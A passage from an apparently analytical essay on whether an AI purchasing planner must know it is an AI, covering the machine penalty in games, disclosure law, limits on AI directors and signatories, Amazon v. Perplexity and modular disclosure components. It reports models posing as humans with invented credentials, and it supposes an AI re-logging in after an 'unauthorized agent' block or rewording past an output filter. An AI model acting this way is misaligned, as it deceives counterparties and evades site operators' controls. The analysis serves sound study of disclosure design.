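Customers thought the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Luo and colleagues found that the effect was weaker when customers had previous experience of AI or when the disclosure came later. A firm in the EU has little room to delay disclosure, because Article 50(1) requires it by the first interaction.

These customers had not asked for the call and lost little by hanging up. A supplier with forty tonnes of tubing to sell has more reason to stay on the line, so we shouldn't expect four out of five steel deals to fall through. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, but it does show that an AI label can strongly affect whether people stay to hear an offer.

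### Trust and cooperation in two-player games

Laboratory researchers found a similar pattern in games of cooperation and called it the machine penalty. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported that cooperation is less efficient when people are told they are dealing with a bot. Godazgar and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that people can become less cooperative or trusting when they learn that behaviour comes from an AI.

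Two years later, Karpus and colleagues offered an explanation other than distrust. According to a summary of their work in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. On this account, the sales manager may hold out for a higher price because he expects the purchasing system to be reasonable and does not mind taking advantage of it.

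Experiments with language models have since tested the penalty with a system that many participants had used themselves. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five standard games in pairs. In each pair, ChatGPT could take over the decisions of one player, who still received the money. In most treatments, the other player made two decisions, one in case the partner decided for themselves and one in case ChatGPT did. People treated ChatGPT worse in all five games:

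| Game | What the researchers measured | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Share of people who trusted the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game | Average amount returned after the partner had trusted them | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (each player gains by defecting, but both lose if both do) | Share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt (cooperation pays best, but only if both cooperate) | Share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
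| Coordination game (both players gain by making matching choices) | Share who made the most common choice | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game (one player proposes a split and the other can veto it) | Average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game | Lowest offer people would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Apart from the last row, these differences are roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. They are smaller than the gap in the three-player game, even though the design may have enlarged them, because having to give one answer for a human and another for ChatGPT encourages people to think about the difference.

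In the last row, participants demanded very slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people accept worse offers from machines because a machine cannot insult them. Participants also trusted ChatGPT less to be kind, which does not fit well with the finding by Karpus and colleagues that people expect AI partners to cooperate as much as humans do.

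It would help an executive AI to know which explanation is right. If the sales manager doubts that the AI will keep its word, the AI can offer guarantees. If he trusts the AI but feels free to exploit it, guarantees will not help, and the AI would do better to show that it is ready to walk away.

Dvorak and colleagues also ran treatments in which participants could not tell whether the partner had delegated the decision. Most participants expected others to delegate, yet they behaved about as well as they did towards a known human. The penalty therefore appeared only when participants knew that the partner had delegated. Disclosure laws remove the uncertainty, so a firm that complies with them accepts a penalty that a silent firm may avoid. Participants may have sensed this, since they delegated 41% of their decisions when the other player would not find out and 38% when the other player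 would.

Other players treated ChatGPT no better than the standard version even when they knew it had been made more like its owner. In these treatments, participants first answered seven questions about their personality, and ChatGPT then decided in line with their answers. Previous use of ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the penalty either, unlike general AI experience in the study by Luo and colleagues.

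### When a disclosed AI does as well as a human

The penalty disappears in other experiments. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemma games, some with other people and some with agents built on language models. Each person played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages twice with that partner before choosing. The researchers told participants whether each partner was a human or a machine.

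Each agent had one of three personas. The selfish agents pursued only their own payoff, the cooperative agents tried to help the human, and the fair agents balanced the human's interests with their own, slightly favouring their own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other humans. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and least with the selfish agents.

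The poor result for the cooperative agents supports the idea that people exploit a machine that always gives way. These agents nearly always kept their promises, while the fair ones occasionally broke theirs. People who played against fair agents also expected more cooperation from other participants than any other group did. Participants still broke promises to fair agents more often than to humans.

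Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling people what their partners were, and the main results did not change. This suggests the agents' conduct explains most of the differences between the three personas. For the chair maker, how the purchasing system negotiates could therefore matter more than whether its emails carry a label. A system that readily concedes, like the models Qian and colleagues tested, would be at a disadvantage.

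Anwar and Georgalos studied longer relationships by having 234 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, either with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or with another person. In each round, both players received 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 37 and the other player received nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

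If both players always cooperate, each earns 5 × 30 = 150 points on average. A player who always defects earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 against a partner who never cooperates again after the first defection, but 5 × 37 = 185 against one who cooperates no matter what. It is therefore rational to exploit a partner who always cooperates, whether human or machine, but not one who retaliates. The chatbot did retaliate, and for longer than people did. It generally opened by cooperating and then copied the human's last move.

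Without communication, people cooperated with the chatbot in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and further chats before every round added less than a percentage point. When people could chat with their partner before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the chatbot than with humans, but the difference was only marginally significant and faded in later games.

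The label still seems to have affected how people cooperated. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Nobody appeared to use tit-for-tat with the chatbot, and the most common strategy was to cooperate regardless of what it did. An executive AI that expected the sales manager to return each concession with one of his own, as he might with a human buyer, could misjudge him even if the overall level of cooperation was the same.

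This experiment does not establish that conversation removes the label penalty, for two reasons. First, the chatbot and the humans behaved differently, and if the chatbot behaved better, that could have hidden a penalty for its label. Second, no humans played other humans without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether, without conversation, people would have cooperated less with the chatbot than with each other.

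Still, the idea that talking helps fits much of the other evidence. In the three-player bargaining game, where the penalty was clear, people could communicate only through proposals. In the sales experiment, they heard the label before any conversation began. An email negotiation, with its week of questions and small concessions, is more like the games that allowed chat.

Other features of business may shrink the penalty too. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines. Suppliers can face similar incentives, such as the prospect of next year's order or a penalty clause in their contract. Godazgar and colleagues mention studies in which the label had little or no detectable effect when people shared cooperative norms or couldn't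 tell who had contributed what. They also cite a partner-choice experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which, according to its title, humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners.

Karpus and colleagues later concluded, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), that the exploitation of AI agents is not common to all cultures. A purchasing system that had learned what to expect from suppliers in one country could be wrong about suppliers in another.

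### How large the difference is on average

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 comparisons from 146 studies. It included only studies in which an artificial partner and a human partner played the same role and performed equally well, so the results come close to measuring the penalty for the AI label alone, though voice and appearance could differ. Effects are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean the artificial partner fared worse.

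People showed much less prosocial behaviour, such as voluntarily sharing money, towards artificial partners (−0.65). They also felt less guilt and fewer moral qualms towards them (−0.38). Their strategic choices in economic games (−0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.01) and their willingness to take a risk by relying on the partner (−0.02) hardly differed.

This suggests that an AI is at a greater disadvantage when it depends on goodwill than when it bargains hard. A sales manager who would move a human buyer's late order to the front of the queue as a favour might not do so for an AI purchasing system, even if he quoted both the same price. An AI manager that relies heavily on favours would then be hurt more by being labelled an AI than one that relies on contracts.

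The bargaining game with 12 points does not fit this pattern well, because players there made worse opening offers to "AI" opponents although money was at stake. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues included only interactions between two parties. With a third player, people can favour one partner at the expense of another, as a seller of scarce steel could if an AI purchasing system were competing with human buyers. The meta-analysis also missed most research on current language models, because its literature search ended in February 2024.

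When the two sides had conflicting goals, people were moderately more satisfied after dealing with an AI than with a human. They may find it easier to lose to a machine, or less unpleasant to argue with one. Greater satisfaction doesn't mean they would accept a worse price, but it could matter to a firm that has to turn down a supplier it wants to buy from again.

### Negotiation, customer service and hiring

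There is much less evidence from actual business than from bargaining games. According to Wang and colleagues, AI agents made by the company Pactum already negotiate with human vendors for Walmart and close deals in days instead of the usual weeks or months. This shows that human suppliers will deal with an AI, but not whether a human buyer would have got better terms from them. Bargaining games leave out the time an AI can save. If it saves a supplier weeks of work, he may be glad to deal with it even though he would concede a little more to a human.

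Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, consider whether people respond to an AI negotiator's warmth or dominance as they would to a human's. They describe the evidence as mixed and propose experiments that keep an agent's manner constant and vary only whether the counterpart is a human or an AI. Until someone runs them in realistic negotiations, estimates of the label penalty in purchasing have to rely on laboratory games and sales calls.

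Zhou and colleagues found that people rated artificial partners as less likeable than human ones in customer service encounters. But when studies measured qualities such as rapport, empathy and attention to the customer's needs, artificial partners scored clearly worse only if participants imagined the encounter. In live interactions there was no significant difference. Surveys that ask customers how they would feel about an AI agent may therefore exaggerate how badly they would treat it.

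Anwar and Georgalos cite Dargnies, Hakimov and Kubler (2024), who found that people are averse to hiring algorithms even when the algorithms outperform human evaluators. An executive AI that recruits staff should allow for this. If the chair maker advertises for a welder and few people apply, the wage may be too low, or welders may dislike being judged by an AI. In the second case, raising the wage would be expensive, and a human interviewer might solve the problem instead.

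### What a planner would have to predict

These tests support a weaker version of the argument's factual premise. People often treat a counterpart worse when they see an AI label, and in the three-player game behaviour could not explain the worse treatment. But the effect ranges from a fall of four-fifths in sales to no detectable difference, and some disclosed agents do better than humans. A rule such as "expect 18% less" would mislead an executive AI nearly as often as assuming that its label makes no difference.

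A good prediction would have to consider how the purchasing system has behaved, whether the sales manager has talked with it at length, whether he can sell to someone else, and what he expects from future orders. A competent negotiator needs most of this information anyway. The AI label is one more fact, and its effect depends on the others.

The experiments also show that people respond to what they believe about the other player. Human players suffered in the bargaining game because others mistook them for AIs, and people who did not know that ChatGPT was deciding treated it like a human. To predict the sales manager's next offer, a planner therefore needs to know what he believes about the chair maker's agent. If everyone receives an accurate label and reads it, that belief matches what the agent is. If a supplier has overlooked the label, a planner that reasoned only from "I am an AI"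 would expect a penalty that the supplier has no reason to impose.

This kind of prediction matters only when the counterparty can choose how to respond. A company registry or a bank that accepts signatures only from humans will reject an AI no matter how fairly it has behaved.

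## What company law, regulators and platforms refuse to accept from an AI

An AI that gets worse prices because of its label can still make a deal, but it cannot perform some business acts at all. If the chair maker's shareholders elect the purchasing system to the board, it does not become a director. If the system signs the annual report in place of the chief financial officer, its signature does not certify the accounts. If an AI planner assigns itself one of these steps, its plan will fail.

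### Offices and signatures reserved for humans

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every member of a company's board to be a natural person, the legal term for a human being. The state's corporation statute does not explicitly require the same of officers such as the chief executive or the treasurer.

The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, and companies can fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 that would void the appointment of almost any director who is not a natural person, but the government had not brought it into force by 2025. Even the looser rule excludes AI systems because, unlike companies, they are not legal persons. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity with the company registry, usually with a passport or other photo ID.

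The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company, or whoever performs similar functions, to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. The prescribed text is in the first person and begins with the name of the individual who signs. An officer cannot have someone else sign under a power of attorney, and faces up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report. An executive AI could prepare the entire report but could not sign the certification.

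### Bills that name AI

Those rules exclude AI systems only incidentally, but some American legislators now want to exclude them explicitly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent an AI system from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company or partnership, and would void any such appointment. The words "similar role" might cover the chair maker's purchasing system even if the firm never gave it a title. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, the bill was still with the House Technology and Innovation Committee in April 2026. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends in December. Summaries from the Missouri House of Representatives show that legislators there proposed the same bar in 2025 and 2026.

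Other states have dealt only with personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece that criticises laws denying AI personhood, counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted one. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs by 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The piece lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor has signed it. Because a director has to be a person of some kind, a law that denies AI personhood keeps an AI off a board even if it doesn't mention company office.

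The Ohio bill would also forbid anyone to consider an AI system self-aware. This would settle the system's legal status but wouldn't change what information it contains. A purchasing system in Ohio could still use the fact that it is an AI when it plans, and the bill would give it another reason to do so.

### Contracts that an automated system can make

An AI can still buy steel. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to act without a human reviewing each action. An electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent even if no human knew what the two had agreed. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, an electronic agent's involvement in forming a contract doesn't make the contract unenforceable, provided that the agent's action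 is legally attributable to the party being bound.

The uniform act's drafters described an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts free to extend the definition to them. So if the purchasing system accepts an offer of forty tonnes of tubing, the contract will normally bind the chair maker, and the sales manager cannot escape it on the grounds that no human read his email. The law is less settled when a system agrees to something that nobody at the firm foresaw or wanted.

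AI status makes one difference here. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent, such as typing 400 tonnes instead of 40, can sometimes cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The firm can prevent such cancellations by having its software request confirmation of every order, and the planner doesn't need to know why the software does this.

Both acts let people refuse to deal electronically. A supplier may insist on paper documents signed in ink, and a website may serve human customers but block software that acts for them.

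### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on the user's behalf. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, says that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. A program sends a label called a user-agent string when it requests a web page. Perplexity declined to send one that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify Comet openly.

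Amazon sued a few days later. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that the complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. According to ForkLog, Perplexity replied that an assistant directed by a person has that person's rights, so it need not identify itself as an AI. The companies disagree about whether a shop may refuse an order from a customer it would otherwise serve because an AI places it.

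In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended her order before it took effect and set it aside on 4 August.

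The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes "whoever" intentionally does so without authorisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon.

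The court said it was not creating a general regime for AI agents, and it left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. On 10 September it let the ruling stand (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. In the latest ruling, on 1 December, the trial court dismissed part of that complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

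Amazon has itself blocked another agent, Meta's assistant Muse. On 20 September, customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions of use (Search Engine Journal, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, 2026). Amazon's instructions to automated visitors exclude 99 agents by name, but Amazon could not add Muse because it has no user-agent string of its own. Amazon also objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

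The ruling in Perplexity's favour may not protect an executive AI. The court relied on Comet's assistant needing a user's direction and working through that user's browser. If the chair maker's system chose what to buy and logged in from the firm's own servers, the chair maker would probably be the one accessing the site. The statute's "whoever" includes companies. The firm would also have accepted the site's terms when it opened the account, so it would be the one in breach, whereas under Article 50(1) the software provider is usually responsible.

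Ordinary browser code can send the user-agent string that Amazon wanted without the planner knowing about it. Responding to the block is harder if the planner doesn't know it is an AI. Suppose a purchasing system ordering drill bits gets the message about an unauthorised AI agent. It may log in again if it believes it is the firm's human purchasing manager, because the message then seems to be about somebody else. A system that recognises itself as the agent stops and asks a colleague to place the order. A filter that halts the session whenever those words appear would have the same effect, but it would also halt on news stories about Amazon that contain them.

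### Buying a castor maker

Most of these rules apply in an acquisition. Suppose the chair maker is a listed Delaware corporation and puts its system in charge of buying a private Delaware company that makes castors. The companies plan to merge, and the deal is large enough to require a filing with the US antitrust agencies.

| Step | What the step requires | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
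| Confidentiality agreement with the owners | A contract attributable to the chair maker | Negotiate it and conclude it as an electronic agent |
| Inspection of the castor maker's records online | Acceptance of the host's terms of use | Read the records, if the terms allow automated users |
| Merger agreement | Approval by both boards and normally a vote of the castor maker's shareholders | Negotiate and draft it, and advise the board |
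| Antitrust filing | Certification by an officer or director, and a sworn statement that the firm intends in good faith to complete the deal | Prepare the documents |
| Certificate of merger | Signature of an authorised officer | Draft it |
| First quarterly report after the merger | Personal certification by the chief executive and chief financial officer | Prepare the figures and the evidence for them |

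The firm could turn this into a table of authority, a list of acts with the name of the person who must perform each one. Large companies already have such tables for their human staff. The purchasing system would look up "antitrust filing", find the general counsel's name, and send her the documents in time for her to read them. It could do this without knowing anything about itself, natural persons or perjury.

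This works for the planned steps because almost every human is excluded from them too, which counts against the argument from disclosure. A human purchasing manager cannot vote as a director or certify the accounts, so a system that mistook itself for that manager would still send each document to the right person. These steps depend on who holds the office, and being an AI becomes decisive only when the host of the records bars automated users or when the plan changes.

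Suppose the general counsel falls ill on the day of the antitrust filing, and no other officer knows the deal well enough to certify it. A human manager running the acquisition could ask the board to make her an officer that afternoon. The system can't learn from the table whether it has the same option. If it knew only that it was not an officer, it might propose its own appointment, and the antitrust agencies could reject a filing it had certified. The waiting period before the companies may merge, usually 30 days, doesn't begin until the agencies have a valid filing, so the mistake could delay the deal by weeks.

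If the system knew why it can't sign, it could rule out its own appointment and start briefing another officer. The firm could instead add the line "Only humans may become officers" to the table, but this helps only if something also connects that line to the system. The fact that the firm's purchasing agent is not human might be enough to connect them, even if the system has no thought about "I".

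### Where the table runs out

The table is least reliable when an official form describes the right signatory by function. Suppose the castor maker has a plating shop that discharges wastewater into a river. Its federal permit comes up for renewal just after the merger, and nobody included this in the table. Environmental Protection Agency rules require a "responsible corporate officer" to sign a company's application. The definition covers presidents, treasurers, certain vice-presidents and any other person who performs similar policy-making or decision-making functions for the company.

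The purchasing system looks for whoever performs such functions at the new castor division and finds that it performs them itself. It sets the budgets, picks the suppliers and decides what the plating shop produces. It meets every part of the description except the word "person", which is easy to overlook. The signer must also certify, under penalty of law, that the application was prepared under their direction or supervision, and the system did direct or supervise it. The more executive work an AI does, the better it fits definitions like this one, and the more important it is that it knows it isn't a person. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification duty likewise extends to people who perform functions similar to those of the two officers it names.

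A final row in the table could send every unlisted document to the legal department. That would catch the permit application, unless the system misfiled it as routine plant paperwork. But an acquisition produces hundreds of documents that no table lists, and most of them don't need an officer. Sending them all to the legal department would cause delays and leave lawyers doing some of the work the firm wanted to automate.

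A table of authority doesn't help the system answer a regulator's direct questions, because the table lists acts and the regulator is asking about facts. An antitrust investigator might ask, "Who decided that the castor maker was worth this price, and when can we interview them?" The system can refer the call to the company's lawyers, as many firms tell their human managers to do. The lawyers will then find that the purchasing system set the price and that no human followed its reasoning.

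If the dispute goes to a federal court, the other side can require the company to provide a witness to testify to what the company knows. The system cannot take the oath, so the company has to prepare a human witness. That is much easier if somebody attended the negotiations, or if the system recorded its reasons in a form that an outsider can follow. A system that knew from the start that it could never testify would have reason to arrange both months before anyone asked for a witness. The company could instead require both precautions on every deal, but it would then pay an employee to follow even negotiations that no regulator will ever examine.

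## The case for leaving disclosure to a separate component

The chair maker could build its purchasing system from several connected programs, so that the one that plans the negotiation never deals with disclosure. If this system bought steel as cheaply as one whose planner knows it is an AI, the argument from disclosure would fail, because the firm would have taken AI status into account without its planner doing so.

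### A chief executive in several parts

Carlsmith sketches an arrangement of this kind for a chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. A second generates plans for which the first predicts high earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other programs. Together they do the planning, though none of the four has the goal of running a profitable and lawful company.

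The sketch extends easily to disclosure, though Carlsmith does not apply it there. Suppose the chair maker's planner proposes to open at €900 a tonne. A forecasting program trained on thousands of past negotiations, some conducted by the purchasing system under its AI label and some by human staff, returns the price at which the supplier will probably settle. That price already includes the label penalty, so the planner can allow for the penalty without knowing that there is a label.

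The same design could handle the lunch invitation at the trade fair. The planner generates several replies, one of which sends a colleague, and the forecaster gives that one the best score. The planner picks it without any information about why it works. If another plan has the system sign an antitrust filing, the program that predicts the judges' verdict rejects it. None of these programs needs to contain the sentence "the purchasing agent is an AI". The forecaster has only learned that deals turn out differently when the system writes than when a colleague does.

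This works only if somebody has already collected the right records and the planner happens to generate the right option. A planner that knew why suppliers were holding back could work out a remedy nobody had tried.

Eric Drexler's work on AI services gives a more general reason to expect such designs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of very advanced AI usually assume something like a mind, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes studying what AI systems do instead, which is to provide services by performing tasks. In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Some services may be agents, but agency is an optional capability in this framework,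 according to a wiki entry edited by Pablo (2022).

Drexler's 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe the automated development of new services as a form of general intelligence. On this approach, the chair maker would respond to a new disclosure law by developing a new compliance service and leaving the planner as it is. This application is inferred from Drexler's framework.

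Carlsmith's warning against inferring what AI needs from what humans use also supports the modular design. Besides self-driving cars, he mentions AlphaStar, an AI system that played the video game StarCraft well. In 2021 it was unclear whether AlphaStar used the high-level planning that one might have expected the game to require. He also mentions squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter, perhaps without planning for it. A human buyer discloses facts about herself because she knows them, but a mail server may be able to disclose the same facts about a planner that doesn't know them.

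### Ways to disclose without the planner

The simplest component is a fixed notice, such as a line at the top of every email or a recording at the start of every call. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, shows that a notice can reach people without relying on the model. One group saw an AI label before chatting with a chatbot, and 97.8% remembered it afterwards. A scan of the transcripts found no conversation in which the chatbot called itself an AI unprompted.

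These people may have learned little from the label. In the group that saw no label, 98% correctly said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% claimed to remember seeing a label. A sales manager who gets an email from a purchasing department has fewer clues about whether an AI wrote it.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that fixed notices also have practical weaknesses. People get used to notices and stop reading them. A well-meaning firm can forget to put one on its phone line, and a phone call has no screen to keep a notice visible.

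A classifier can handle direct questions about whether the system is a machine. It screens each incoming message before the planner receives it and sends a set answer if the message contains such a question. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) pairs more than 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?" with more than 2,500 similar messages, such as "Do you know about robotics?", for which a bare confirmation would be wrong or incomplete.

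The best classifier used BERT, an early language model. It found 93.7% of the questions in a test on 370 newly collected messages. On the dataset, it confidently misclassified messages such as "r u an machine" and "please tell me you are a person". A hand-written grammar raised no false alarms on the new messages but found fewer than half of the questions. A current language model would probably do better than either.

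The scripted answer can be short. Gros and colleagues asked people to rate the appropriateness of possible replies on a seven-point scale. "I am a chatbot" scored 6.3, compared with 2.6 for "Sorry, I don't know". Adding who made the chatbot and what it was for hardly changed the score.

Gros and colleagues also tried telling the speaking model what it was. They gave Blender, a research chatbot, a persona stating that it was a chatbot and knew it was not a person, then asked it the question in 100 different ways. It confirmed that it was not human 43 times and claimed to be human 28 times. In 25 cases it did both, saying "Yes, I am human" and then calling itself a chatbot. Blender was tiny by today's standards, but the result still favours a separate component, because a classifier with a set answer would not have contradicted itself in any of those cases.

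Later work has added filters on the model's output. Gausen and colleagues describe filters that detect a question about identity and then either trigger a disclosure or block an evasive reply. A developer can update such a filter without retraining the model, though cleverly worded messages can bypass it.

Gausen and colleagues argue against relying on external components and want disclosure to be a property of the model, because they worry that fraudsters will remove any component they can. They would accept a filter if the developer coupled it so closely to the model that a customer could not easily remove it. Their concern gives regulators a good reason to distrust removable filters, but it does not show that a planner would be worse at its job in a firm that leaves its filter in place.

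A monitor is needed to notice when a counterparty is confused but has asked nothing. It has to know that the sender is an AI, read both sides of the correspondence, and judge after each message whether the other person seems to think they are dealing with a human. Gros and colleagues classed statements such as "you are a nice person" as ambiguous because, without context, it is unclear whether they call for a correction. Their classifiers processed messages one at a time, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a monitor would spot a false belief that builds up over a week.

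False alarms would be common even with a good monitor, because confusion is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages come from confused people, and the monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would send nine useful corrections and about twenty unnecessary ones. The unnecessary corrections would be legal, but a supplier who has read the label every day may find them tiresome.

The monitor must also check what the planner writes. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022) asked people to rate whether a machine could truthfully say the things said in about 900 short dialogues. They judged 20–30% of the utterances impossible for a machine in some sources commonly used to train chatbots. The paper then built classifiers to detect such utterances. A classifier like this could stop the planner from writing that a film made it cry. "We visited your mill in March" is harder to catch, because it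 may be true of the firm but false of the system.

Credentials let the supplier check a disclosure instead of taking it on trust. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which cover Article 50, suggest in a footnote keeping credentials in the EU's digital identity wallets or in the business wallets the Commission has proposed. The wallet would hold a signed statement that the agent is an AI, that it acts for the chair maker, and perhaps that it may agree contracts worth up to €50,000. The mail server would attach the statement, and the supplier's software would verify it and show the sales manager the result. The software must show the result to a person because the Commission does not consider a marking that only machines can read sufficient on its own.

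### What the planner has to be told

The table matches each legal trigger to a component that could handle it.

| What makes disclosure due | What has to be detected | What can detect it | What the planner must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with a person | A new name in the thread, or a new voice on a call | Mail server or phone system | Nothing |
| A chance that a person will read the message | Nothing, if every message carries a label | No detector needed | Nothing |
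| A question about the system's nature | The question, in any wording | Classifier | That the question came up and what the answer was |
| Signs of confusion | A false belief, or a sentence by the planner that could cause one | Monitor | What the correction was and which claims to avoid |
| The Commission's request that agents name their principal | Which company the deal is for | Order database or credential | Which company it represents |
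| A key step with the firm's own staff | That an approval or report is due | Approval software | Nothing |

Most rows support the modular design, since a fixed label handles the commonest triggers.

A counterparty's questions and confusion are harder to keep from the planner. Once the classifier answers "I am an AI acting for the chair maker", the sales manager replies to that sentence and probably quotes it. The planner then reads that whoever writes from its address is an AI. Engineers could delete the quotation, but the planner would then get replies to a message it never saw. Even the fixed label tends to come back in quoted text at the bottom of the supplier's emails.

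The planner might also work out that it is an AI. Carlsmith notes that a sophisticated system may draw inferences nobody anticipated, and a planner that answers hundreds of emails an hour and never attends a meeting has plenty of evidence. The firm would have to work to keep it ignorant, with no obvious commercial gain. As with training on internet text, though, this makes the planner likely to know but doesn't guarantee that it will.

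### The questions that come after disclosure

A stronger objection starts from the sales manager's reaction to the label. Before he commits forty tonnes of tubing, he may want to know more about the AI he is dealing with.

The sales manager might ask, "Who authorised you?" A human purchasing manager could say that buying steel is her job and has been for six years. A planner that models itself on such a manager may give the same answer, which would be absurd in a message labelled as coming from an AI. The sales manager wants to know which person or board delegated the authority, how far it goes, and whether the chair maker will honour a deal that no human has read.

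Or the sales manager asks, "Do you also negotiate for my rival?" He wants to know whether a competing steel mill uses the same software to sell its own tubing, because he worries that his prices could reach it. A planner that takes itself for a human employee would interpret this as a question about moonlighting and answer, "No, I only work for this company." That answer may be false in the sense he meant, and he may quote his lowest price because of it.

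Knowing that it is an AI would help the planner understand this question but not answer it. The planner would also have to know which other firms use the software and whether any data pass between them. The software company may be the only one with that information, in which case even a fully self-aware planner would have to ask for it.

R-U-A-Robot contains similar cases. It excludes questions such as "do you have feelings?" from those the set answer should handle, because confirming that the system is not human would not be enough to answer them. Another example, "You sound like a bot. Can I talk to a real person?", is a request for action. The classifier would leave such messages to the rest of the system, which for the chair maker is the planner.

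Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how sixteen language models handle indirect questions about themselves by asking how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three related questions. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of their answers. When instructed to act as a human professional, such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, they did so in 36.2%, and some described a medical training they never had.

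Under neutral instructions, the models in this test readily disclosed that they were AIs, but their answers changed with their assigned role. A label above the message would not have changed that role, so a planner that writes as a human purchasing manager could well contradict its label. The test is also evidence against the idea that self-knowledge solves the problem, because the models had this knowledge and often did not use it.

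### Repairs and their costs

The chair maker could filter the planner's answers. The filter would catch "I've been doing this job for six years", but not "No, I only work for this company", which a machine could truthfully say. To catch the second sentence, the filter would have to understand what the sales manager meant by his question, which is part of the negotiator's work.

Filtering creates another problem when it catches a message. If the filter rejects "I'll drive over on Thursday" without giving a reason, the planner may try "I'll take the train" instead. If it gives the reason, the planner learns that the sender is an AI.

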